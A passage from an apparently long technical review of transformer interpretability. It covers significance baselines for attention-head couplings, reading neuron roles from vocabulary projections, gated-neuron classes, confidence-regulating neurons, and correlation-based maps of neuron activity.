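For heads, the average squared coupling under random orientation is also exactly $1/d$, however many directions the heads use. The variation around that average depends on how concentrated each head's weights are. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared weight that goes to its $k$-th direction, and $q_\ell$ the same share for the writer. Wang's formula for the variance can then be written as

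$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)} \left(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac1d\right)\left(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac1d\right)$$

The sum $\sum_k p_k^2$ equals 1 for a component with a single direction, such as a neuron, and 1/64 for a head that uses 64 directions equally. Random couplings between heads that spread their weight widely therefore stay much closer to the average than random couplings between neurons. Subtracting the average, $1/d$, from a pair's squared coupling and dividing by the standard deviation gives a z-score, which puts all pairs on the same scale.

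Pairs of heads can also score well below chance on this scale. Two neurons at right angles score only −0.7, because random directions often have a squared cosine near zero. Two heads have many combinations of directions, and all of them are very unlikely to be perpendicular by chance. Wang calculates that one pair of heads in GPT-2 small would score −36 if every combination were perpendicular.

By this standard, 70–89% of head pairs in each of the seven trained models are more than two standard deviations from chance, averaged over connections into keys, queries and values. In GPT-2 small, 55% of connections into keys have a z-score of at least 2, and another 34% have one of −2 or less. For queries, the figures are 61% and 27%. Most connections into values are below chance, with 25% above and 65% below. Wang leaves open why so many value connections are below chance.

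This makes random orientation a poor standard for choosing which connections to draw. Across the three routes in GPT-2 small, 47% of the 28,512 candidates score at least 2, and a diagram with over 13,000 lines among 144 heads would be unreadable. Wang therefore uses another comparison to select connections. It groups together all candidates that use the same route and span the same number of layers, such as connections into keys three layers later. Within each group, a pair's score is

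$$z = \frac{C - \mathrm{median}}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the group's couplings from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the couplings follow a bell curve. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation instead would let the strongest connections inflate the estimate of normal variation, by up to five times in GPT-2 small, and would remove 61% of the selected connections.

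The remaining step limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected pairs that are accidents. Each score has a p-value, the probability that an ordinary pair from the group would score at least as high. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values for one route from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and selects the first $k$ pairs. Each route in GPT-2 small has 9,504 candidate pairs. If the procedure selects 350 of them, their p-values are at most $0.05 \times 350 / 9{,}504 \approx 0.0018$. At that threshold, 9,504 ordinary pairs would produce about 17.5 accidental selections, which is 5% of 350.

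The procedure selects 1,051 connections between heads in GPT-2 small, or 3.7% of the candidates. It selects about 7.6% in both Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B. The result for GPT-2 small doesn't depend much on how the procedure estimates normal variation. A version that estimates it from the middle half of the scores selects 987 connections, 986 of which are in the original set.

A false discovery here is a pair that is ordinary for its group, not a pair with random orientation. If every pair in a group were ten standard deviations above chance, almost all of them would fail the comparison with similar pairs, although chance could not explain any of them. The 5% limit therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the selected connections do something, or that the rejected ones do nothing. The limit also assumes that ordinary couplings follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true. The original proof for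 the procedure assumes independent tests, but many of these pairs share a head.

Using a separate group for each distance also affects what we can conclude about long-range connections. In GPT-2 small, 6.4% of head pairs one layer apart have at least one route that passes the test, compared with 13.9% of pairs ten layers apart. Exceptional pairs are therefore more common at long range, relative to what is normal there, but distant heads aren't necessarily more strongly coupled on average.

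Yamagiwa and colleagues reached a similar view of the random baseline with their projection kernel. Two randomly oriented 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream would score about 5.3 out of 64 on average. They compared the distribution of these random scores with the observed scores for all 16 pairings of query, key, value and output matrices, and even the closest pairing had a noticeably different spread. They advise caution with significance tests against random orientation and recommend a baseline built from observed weights, which Wang's groups provide.

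### Changes during training

Wang also compared head pairs with random orientation at several points in training. A randomly initialised model with GPT-2's shape has about 2% of pairs above a z-score of 2 and 2% below −2 on every route, as it should if the calculation is right. EleutherAI has published intermediate versions of the Pythia models, which show how the pattern changes. For Pythia-160m, the percentages above and below chance are:

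| Training step | Into keys | Into queries | Into values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| 16,000 | 58 / 22 | 71 / 15 | 25 / 56 |
| 143,000 (released) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |

Strong coupling into keys and queries is widespread after a thousand steps, under 1% of the way through training. Coupling below chance mostly appears later, although the value route already has a little at step 1,000. Pythia-2.8B follows the same order. At step 1,000, 79% of its key connections and 84% of its query connections are above chance, and no connections on any route are below chance. By the end of training, half of its value connections are below chance. Its published files for step 0 contain the final weights, so that model has no untrained starting point for comparison.

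Training, not the architecture, therefore produces these alignments. But it's unclear why nearly all couplings into keys and queries rise together early on, at step 1,000. Most heads may have started to read and write a few common directions, or thousands of separate links may have formed quickly. Wang's training history covers only heads, so it doesn't show when the neuron wires form.

### From "above chance" to "connected"

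Common directions could distort comparisons between neurons too. Suppose every neuron's write and read vectors had a cosine of 0.3, positive or negative, with one shared direction. That direction alone would contribute 0.09 or −0.09 to every pair's cosine, two and a half times the size of a typical random value. Many pairs would look unusually well aligned without having any particular relation to each other.

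For GPT-2 small, there is good evidence against this version of the worry. Such a shared direction would make the neuron cosines vary more than twice as much as random ones, but Wang finds that their spread is within 3% of the theoretical $1/\sqrt d$. A contribution with the same sign in every pair could leave the spread unchanged, but it would shift the whole distribution, and the observed distribution follows the random one closely except in the tail. GPT-Neo-125M is also somewhat reassuring. It has the fewest wires of the seven models, even though a single dimension accounts for 43% of the variance in its residual stream, which seems likely to inflate cosines.

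However, the 3% match doesn't rule out a direction shared by a small group of neurons, because Wang estimates the spread with a robust measure that largely ignores extreme values. Suppose 1% of write vectors and 1% of read vectors each had a cosine of 0.5 with a common direction. About one pair in 10,000, or some 62,000 pairs in GPT-2 small, would then have both vectors in this group and a cosine of around 0.25. These pairs would barely change the robust spread, but there would be about as many of them as the 55,991 that Wang counts above 0.25.

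These would still be real connections, because each writer would affect each reader's input. But calling them 62,000 separate connections would be misleading if a few hundred neurons were all using one channel. Counting the different neurons in the strongest pairs, and the distinct directions they use, would help distinguish a shared channel from separate connections.

Using the projection kernel, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that heads commonly share directions. A signal can pass from output matrices to the matrices that read from the residual stream, and the overlap between these differed greatly from chance. So did the overlap between two heads' query matrices, although no signal passes between them. Two query matrices can overlap simply because both heads look for the same information.

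Activity on real text also suggests that wires tend to join neurons that are active on related text, and are unlikely to be mostly dormant leftovers in the weights. In GPT-2 small, the median correlation given earlier was 0.31 for wired pairs and 0.03 for random pairs. Squared, these mean that a linear relation between the two neurons accounts for about 10% of the variation in wired pairs and 0.1% in random pairs.

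However, shared input could produce the same correlations. Some neurons write in roughly the same direction as they read, which strengthens a signal already in the stream. If a later neuron's read vector matches the write vector of one of these neurons, it will usually match that neuron's read vector too. Both neurons then respond to the original signal, and they would be correlated even if the earlier one contributed nothing. In the gated models mentioned above, the median cosine between a neuron's linear input vector and its write vector is highest in the early-middle layers and drops below zero in later layers, so this explanation may fit early neurons better than late ones.

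Random pairs are a weak comparison because they rarely share much input. A fairer comparison would use unwired pairs whose read vectors are as similar as those of the wired pairs. If the wired pairs were still more strongly correlated, the wires would be a more likely cause. It would also help to know whether the cosines and correlations tend to share a sign, which the absolute values don't show. Ablating the earlier neuron would be the most direct test of any single wire. Wang's only neuron ablation removes neurons that feed attention heads, so the wires between neurons have not yet been tested this way.

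## Reading a neuron's role from its connections

If a map contains a wire from neuron 1,200 in layer 3 to neuron 87 in layer 9, we learn very little from it unless we know what at least one of the two neurons does. The weights can help us find out, because they also link each neuron to the tokens that enter the network and the tokens the network predicts. Wang's map doesn't distinguish between tokens, but calculating the link to each token separately gives two lists of words, one for inputs and one for predictions, which are much easier to interpret than a single score.

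### Tokens in and tokens out

Let $e_t$ be the vector that the embedding assigns to token $t$, and let $u_t$ be the direction in the final stream that raises the token's logit, the score that determines its probability. A neuron with folded read vector $\tilde r$ and write vector $w$ then has two numbers for every token:

$$\text{excitation}_t = \tilde r \cdot e_t, \qquad \text{promotion}_t = u_t \cdot w$$

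GPT-2 small's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so researchers usually look only at the few dozen highest and lowest entries. If "river", "lake" and "canal" are at the top of the excitation list, the neuron probably responds to bodies of water. If "river" has a promotion of 0.8 and the neuron outputs 2, the logit of "river" rises by 1.6 before the final normalisation rescales it. A rise of 1.6 makes a token about five times as likely relative to a token whose logit is unchanged. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between entries matter.

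In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used the second list to interpret MLP layers. They treated each layer's output as an update to a running prediction, and found that write vectors often promote a small set of related tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) applied the same idea to every neuron in five versions of GPT-2 medium. It describes "prediction" neurons, which raise the logits of a group of tokens, and "suppression" neurons, which lower them. Many neurons of both kinds act on the same group, such as tokens for years. The paper suggests this is because several neurons with partly independent errors give a better estimate together than one alone. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, which might have produced these patterns artificially, but five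 Pythia models gave largely the same results.

Both lists cover only direct paths, so they work best near the ends of the network. The stream that a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 reads contains little more than the token's code, the position's code and the output of one layer of attention heads. A layer-9 neuron reads a stream that nine earlier layers have added to, and it may respond mainly to something they computed. A last-layer neuron writes straight to the final normalisation and unembedding, but later layers can alter what a layer-3 neuron writes.

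The preprint *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) measured how an MLP responds to a small addition to the stream in a random direction. Across ten gated models, the MLP subtracted 15% to 46% of the addition on average, but it amplified between a fifth and a third of the directions. An early neuron's promotion list can therefore overstate or understate the neuron's eventual effect on a token, or even give it the wrong sign.

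### Separating a neuron's roles with ROTATE

A neuron with several roles has a list that mixes tokens from each. The preprint *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes ROTATE, a method that tries to separate the roles using only the weights.

The method relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. If $z$ is the list of a vector's dot products with all $V$ token directions, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the list's mean and standard deviation, then

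$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=1}^{V}\left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A vector that raised the scores of 0.5% of tokens, lowered those of another 0.5% by the same amount and left the rest unchanged would have a kurtosis of 100. Earlier work had found neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that strongly promote a single concept. Avrahamy and colleagues compared these with random neurons from the same layers, and found that the median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama and 95% in OLMo. They therefore guessed that a neuron with several roles is a mixture of directions that each have high kurtosis.

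To find one of these directions, ROTATE turns the neuron's vector $w$ into a new vector $v$ of the same length and adjusts $v$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z_v)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $z_v$ is the token list for $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. The first term favours directions that affect few tokens strongly. The second keeps $v$ close to $w$, since otherwise the search could settle on a direction that has nothing to do with the neuron. Despite the method's name, each "rotation" is a reflection,

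$$v = w - 2\,\frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h$$

with a learned vector $h$. This is no real restriction, because a suitable reflection can take $w$ to any other vector of the same length.

Running the search again would usually find the same direction. ROTATE therefore masks the tokens with the most extreme scores for $v$, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis, and then looks for another direction. It also masks "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in training, because their extreme vectors would otherwise pull the search towards them. After 50 rounds, ROTATE has a set of directions, called vocabulary channels, that together reproduce the original vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

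Avrahamy and colleagues tested the method on 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. They split each neuron's gate vector, one of its two read vectors, into channels and had a language model describe every channel. The method finds the channels without using any text, but the descriptions depend on text because the language model received each channel's top 50 tokens together with the passages that activated the channel most.

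In the faithfulness test, a language model wrote 40 texts that matched a description and 40 that did not. A description passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. The completeness test began with passages that strongly activated the neuron. A language model picked the description of the relevant channel from five options, so random guessing would score 0.20 on average. For comparison, the researchers decomposed the same vectors using features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to represent a model's activations using many units, only a few of which are active at once.

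| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, better SAE method | Faithfulness, random | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, better SAE method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

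ROTATE did better in every layer. The SAEs were built to decompose activations, though, and the researchers had to adapt them to weights.

The researchers also removed channels from the neurons. Removing the channel that best matched the current input made the neuron's activation fall towards zero, while removing another channel left it nearly unchanged. This result is partly built into the test, because the best-matching channel is defined as the one with the largest dot product with the input. The evidence from the write vectors is more independent. The researchers inserted a write vector into the model after a prompt that gets the model to put the vector into words. Removing a channel cut the frequency of that channel's own tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average.

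Finally, they merged the channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons. A language model then compared these with other methods' descriptions for 150 Llama neurons. On passages that activated a neuron moderately, ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons with those from a strong method based on activating text. On the passages that activated a neuron most, they nearly tied with those from a simpler method that combines activating text with top tokens. Text-based descriptions seem to capture a neuron's peak behaviour well but miss some of its weaker roles.

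### What gated neurons do with what they read

The vocabulary isn't the only thing to compare a neuron's vectors with. Comparing them with one another indicates whether the neuron strengthens, weakens or replaces the signal it detects. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* sorts gated neurons into six classes this way, counting a cosine as strong if its size is at least 0.5:

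| Class | Linear input vector and write vector | Gate vector and write vector | Effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Strong, positive | Strong | Adds to the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Strong, positive | Weak | The same, if a separate condition holds |
| Depletion | Strong, negative | Strong | Reduces the direction it detects |
| Conditional depletion | Strong, negative | Weak | The same, if a separate condition holds |
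| Proportional change | Weak | Strong | Changes the gate's direction by an amount that the linear input sets |
| Orthogonal output | Weak | Weak | Writes something different from what it reads |

In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fall into one of the first five classes, and up to half do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The last few layers have fewer neurons in the first five classes, and those are more often depletion or proportional change neurons. The other 11 models follow broadly the same pattern, but GPT-2, which has no gates, does not. Its depletion-like neurons are mostly in earlier layers.

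A conditional depletion neuron in OLMo-7B shows how the classes can be used together with token lists. Both of its read vectors respond when the stream points away from "these" and towards words such as "today" and "nowadays". The neuron then promotes "these", which makes sense because "these days" could come next.

The layer pattern may arise because early enrichment neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the stream represents Ireland, and late depletion neurons remove information the next prediction doesn't need. The work that proposed this explanation plans ablations to test it but reports none. Dam and Gopalakrishnan cite a follow-up with the same lead author, which found that depletion neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative.

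Negative gate values also complicate the class names. SiLU, the usual gate function, falls to about −0.28 for moderately negative inputs. If an enrichment neuron has a linear input of 2 and a gate input of 3, it adds about 5.7 times its write vector to the stream. If the gate input is −1.28 instead, it subtracts about 0.56 times the same vector, which weakens the direction it detected. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at any given token. On most tokens, many enrichment neurons therefore slightly weaken the direction they detect.

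To test whether this matters, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. In the layers they studied, its MLPs initially cancelled an amount equal to about 34% of the previous layer's output. This fell to zero in the altered model but was still 32% in a control given the same training with the gate function unchanged. The altered model also predicted text worse, with a loss of 2.89 against 2.72. The experiment is good causal evidence about negative gate values, but it changed every neuron at once, so it didn't test the classes individually.

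A neuron that weakens a signal isn't necessarily correcting a mistake. An earlier study had interpreted the cancellation between neighbouring layers as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that MLPs subtract the previous layer's output for a different token at least as strongly as they subtract its output for the current one, so much of the subtraction seems to be indiscriminate.

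### Neurons that regulate confidence

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that increasing the activation of the entropy neurons mentioned earlier, which are in GPT-2's last layer, strongly affected the entropy of the prediction, and named them for this effect. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over possible next tokens. The neurons' long write vectors also suggest that they have a use, because training penalises large weights and should have shrunk a long vector with no use. A list of promoted tokens would show almost no effect, since the neurons change all the logits by nearly the same amount.

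*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons do this. The paper splits GPT-2 small's unembedding into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the unembedding responds to each. The response is almost zero for roughly the last dozen, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. They therefore affect the logits mainly by making the final normalisation shrink every other signal. Suppose the only two candidate tokens have logits of 4 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron halves both logits, that probability drops to 73%, but the first token is still more likely than the second.

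To check this, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, then repeated the test with the normalisation factor held at its original value. Holding the factor fixed made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect, but no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

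These neurons can limit the damage from confident mistakes. When GPT-2 small reads a passage a second time, it becomes very sure of what comes next. Holding one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first reading cut the entropy of its predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model considerably less certain. Someone looking only at the passages that activate this neuron might well have concluded that it detects repetition.

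Later work supports the mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that ablating the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 medium no longer had an effect once the model's normalisation was replaced with a linear operation. Their role in newer models is less clear. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), they barely change when a base model is trained further into an assistant, so they can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating them switches a model between answering from its context and answering from stored knowledge more often than ablating random sets of neurons does. Regulating confidence may therefore have more specific effects than the mechanism suggests.

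Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that shift every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One of them, in Pythia 410M, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Someone who looks only at the top few tokens could easily miss this role, because it becomes clear only when they compare the whole list with token frequencies.

### Where the weights mislead

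Most neurons are harder to interpret than these examples. The case studies of gated neurons all come from OLMo-7B's last layers, and the researchers chose them partly because they were easy to interpret. For the random neurons in Gemma, Avrahamy and colleagues tried a simpler version of ROTATE that repeatedly takes the top tokens from a neuron's list and masks them. It performed no better than chance, so reading off the top tokens is a poor way to find a typical neuron's separate roles, at least in that model.

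A neuron's role is also hard to read from the vocabulary when no single word describes it. For example, a neuron might detect that the current token is inside a quotation. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers where the residual stream lines up well with the vocabulary, and found that ROTATE's advantage over random channels is greatest in middle-to-late layers. Early layers are particularly difficult in models like Llama 3.1, which use different matrices for embedding and unembedding.

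Even a description that fits the weights can be wrong about when a neuron is active. In both Gemma layers, more than half of ROTATE's channel descriptions failed the faithfulness test. A depletion neuron in OLMo-7B shows how this can happen. Its two read vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.72, so a positive gate value should come with a negative linear input, making the neuron's output negative. But its output is often positive, frequently on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

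Small negative values are also easy to overlook. Kong et al. (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, removed only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity in a small group of neurons, which damaged the models' handling of grammar. A control ablation that raised overall prediction error by the same amount did more harm on tests unrelated to grammar. Describing such a neuron by the tokens that excite it most would leave out its contribution to syntax.

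## Maps drawn from neurons' joint activity

Because weights can be a poor guide to when a neuron is active, some researchers map connections from recorded activity instead. They correlate the activity of every pair of neurons over general text, link the strongly correlated pairs in a graph, and search the graph for groups, hubs and other patterns.

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i(t)$ at position $t$ and average activation $\bar a_i$, its correlation with neuron $j$ is

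$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (a_i(t)-\bar a_i)(a_j(t)-\bar a_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_i(t)-\bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_j(t)-\bar a_j)^2}}$$

The correlation between two neurons is the cosine between their recordings after subtracting each one's average, so chance affects it much as it affects coupling scores. For two unrelated neurons recorded at $N$ independent positions, the typical size of the correlation is about $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, or 0.03 for 1,000 positions. More text lowers this chance level, whereas the level for virtual weights is fixed by the width of the residual stream. Over ten million positions, the chance level for correlations would be about 0.0003 (somewhat higher in practice, because neighbouring tokens are related), and almost every pair of neurons would exceed it. A significance test therefore helps little in deciding which lines to draw, and the threshold is largely a matter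 of judgement.

### Choices that change the graph

The choice of text matters because mixing different kinds of text can create correlations between neurons. For example, if two neurons are active throughout computer code and inactive in prose, but vary independently within code, they will correlate strongly on a corpus that is half code and half prose, and not at all on code alone.

When measuring correlations between neurons, researchers can use every position in a text or take one position from each of many texts. Using every position lets a few extreme values dominate the result. For example, suppose two neurons are uncorrelated at 999 of 1,000 positions, but at the remaining position both rise 50 standard deviations above their averages, as calculated from the other 999. Their correlation over all 1,000 positions will be about 0.7.

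Taking the absolute value of each correlation gives the same score to pairs of neurons that are active together and pairs that are active at opposite times. Keeping only positive correlations drops the opposed pairs. A graph of one layer is much smaller than a graph of the whole network, but none of its lines can represent a direct connection.

### A correlation without a connection

Shared input can also make unconnected neurons in different layers correlate, like the two neurons earlier that both respond to French. A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose neurons A and B, in layers 5 and 8, both read a signal from neuron C in layer 2, and no signal passes from A to B by any route. A and B each output C's value plus something from a source of their own:

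| Token | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A and B each correlate at 0.89 with C and at 0.80 with each other. Subtracting C's contribution leaves 2, 0, 2, 0 for A and 2, 0, 0, 2 for B, and these remainders have a correlation of zero.

When a shared source is the only reason that two neurons correlate, and its effects are linear, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the source:

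$$\rho_{AB} = \rho_{AC}\,\rho_{BC}$$

The false link between A and B is therefore weaker than the two real ones, but a threshold can't reliably separate false links from real ones across a whole network. A direct connection elsewhere may produce a correlation of only 0.3, so a threshold high enough to remove the false link would remove that connection too.

A partial correlation compares two neurons after removing whatever the other recorded units can predict, and it would correctly give zero here. In GPT-2 small, that means controlling for more than 36,000 other neurons, as well as the attention heads and token codes that they may share as inputs. A partial correlation doesn't have a direction either. The order of the layers rules out B affecting A within a single run of the model, but it doesn't establish that A affects B.

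### Predicting perplexity from a graph

In the preprint *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether correlations within a layer indicate how well a model predicts the text it is reading. They made a separate graph for each passage of 256 to 1,024 tokens from a collection of web pages, or about 10,000 graphs per model. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream (768 per layer in GPT-2 small), not MLP neurons, so the graphs, unlike virtual weights, depend on the choice of coordinates for the stream.

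They then trained probes, which are small separate models, to predict each passage's perplexity from its list of correlations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high when the text surprises the model. For comparison, they trained similar probes on activations. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in perplexity that each probe explained, for passages it hadn't seen in training:

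| Model | Activations, linear probe | Activations, MLP probe | Correlations, linear probe | Correlations, MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The $R^2$ stayed above 0.6 when the researchers kept only the strongest 1% of correlations. Thinned graphs also worked in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

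These predictions are strong, but the comparison is uneven. GPT-2 small gives 768 activations at one position of one layer and 294,528 distinct correlations, so the correlations' advantage may come partly from having more numbers. The correlations may also reveal what kind of text the model is reading, and some kinds are easier to predict than others. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a probe identified the subject of an exam question about 9% better from correlations than from activations. Passage length could also contribute, since longer passages give the model more context and make the correlations less noisy.

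Most of the graph seems to depend little on subject matter. The average graphs for ten exam subjects all correlated above 0.9 with one another, although those for mathematics, physics and engineering were closer to each other than to the one for law. The hubs, the coordinates with the highest total connection to the others, were also stable. In both Qwen2.5 models the researchers checked, nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs in the average graph were hubs in every passage.

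To test whether the hubs matter, Zheng and colleagues zeroed 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer at every token and measured the accuracy of five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Zeroing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. Zeroing hubs lowered it the most, with drops ranging from 45% in the smallest model to 70% in the largest. These drops are probably relative to each model's original accuracy, which would leave the models close to guessing.

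The experiment is good evidence that the hubs matter, but it doesn't test the connections between them. Zeroing a coordinate of the stream erases what every earlier component wrote there, and can also change how the next normalisation rescales the other coordinates. If a hub's value is usually far from zero, zeroing it puts the model in a very unusual state. The comparison with highly active coordinates partly addresses this, but replacing each coordinate with its average would disturb the model less.

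### Comparing networks by the shape of their graphs

Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, use every threshold instead of choosing one. They link every pair of neurons, weight each link by the absolute value of the pair's correlation, then remove the links one at a time from weakest to strongest. Each removal either breaks a loop or splits a connected group in two. In the three-neuron example, removing the link between A and B, at 0.80, breaks the only loop. Removing the other two links, both at 0.89, leaves three separate neurons.

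The result is two sorted lists, one of the correlations whose removal broke a loop and one of those whose removal split a group. For 192 neurons, 18,145 links break loops and 191 split groups. The method measures the distance between two graphs by comparing their lists entry by entry. The lists don't record which neurons each link joined, so the method can't identify individual connections, but it can compare networks that started from different random weights, where neuron 17 in one has no particular counterpart in the other.

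The researchers trained small classifiers on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained 20 networks without regularisation and 20 with each of three common regularisation methods. The graphs covered 192 hidden neurons for MNIST and 384 for the other two datasets, leaving out the convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 networks. An algorithm sorted each dataset's 80 graphs into four clusters. The researchers scored the clusters by purity, the share of graphs that belong to the most common type of network in their cluster.

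Purity was 0.78 for digits, 0.87 for clothing and 0.88 for CIFAR-10. Comparing the correlation matrices neuron by neuron gave only 0.32 to 0.51, as expected when the order of the neurons is arbitrary. An older topological method reached 0.98 on CIFAR-10, but methods of that type become too slow beyond a few hundred neurons, while the new method compares graphs with thousands of neurons in about a second. The way a network was trained therefore leaves a recognisable pattern in its neurons' joint activity, at least in networks this small.

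In another experiment, each graph came from images of a single class, such as the digit 7. Sorting these graphs into ten clusters gave a purity of 0.46 to 0.57. Songdechakraiwut and Wu compare this with a chance level of 0.1, but in a random cluster of 20 graphs from ten classes, the most common class would usually have about four members. Chance is therefore nearer 0.2, which is still well below the result. They conclude that the networks process each class through a distinct mechanism, but the graphs might differ because images vary more, or in different ways, in some classes than in others.

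### Testing groups of attention heads

Units may vary together because they do a job together or because they respond to a shared source. In the preprint *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) therefore treats groups found from activity as candidates, and accepts a group only if ablating it does more damage than ablating random heads.

Xu took one token position from each of 2,000 examples and recorded the largest share of attention that each head gave to any single position. This measures how focused a head is, whatever it focuses on. Xu counted each head as "on" in the half of the examples where it was most focused, then fitted a statistical model that predicted each head's state from the states of all the others. The coupling between two heads therefore reflected dependence that the remaining heads didn't explain, much like a partial correlation. A clustering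 algorithm then grouped the heads by these couplings.

The procedure isn't entirely free of prior assumptions about behaviour. Xu chose the number of groups, and in most cases the group to test, partly by how well they matched existing labels for heads, such as "attends to the previous token". The test set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and compared the damage with that from five random sets of the same size:

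| Model and text | Heads in group | Change in loss | Average change for random sets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | Passed |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | Passed weakly |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | Passed |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | Passed |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | Failed |

Four of the five proposals passed, but they aren't equally convincing. When the task was to continue a repeated pattern in synthetic text, OLMo 1B predicted only 1% of the tokens correctly before any ablation. The best evidence comes from OLMo 1B on natural text, where removing ten heads cut accuracy from 28% to 10%, while removing random sets of heads slightly improved the loss.

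Removing the group of heads from Pythia 1B lowered the correct token's logit by 3 on natural text but barely changed the loss. Xu attributes this to later layers that partly make up for the missing heads. A simpler possibility is that most logits fell together, which would leave the probabilities almost the same. Accuracy dropped from 28% to 21%, so the group has some effect, but the fall in one logit isn't a reliable measure of the effect's size.

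Five random sets is also a small sample. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, drew 1,000 random sets for a similar test and another 1,000 matched by layer. Layer matching would be useful for Xu's natural-text results because both successful groups are in the first few layers, where ablation may do more damage in general.

The failed proposal came from OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 64 alternative MLPs and a router that chooses which of them process each token. On natural text, the clusters barely matched the head labels. Xu then divided the examples by their routing patterns and found a much better match within one subset, better than any from ten random divisions. The heads' joint activity was statistically clear, but ablating the resulting group improved the model's predictions, so the group's net effect on them was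 harmful. The improvement was even larger on examples outside that subset.

Xu's groups also depended heavily on the text. In the same model, the groups from synthetic text and those from natural text had an agreement of 0.00 to 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

### Wiring and activity in brains

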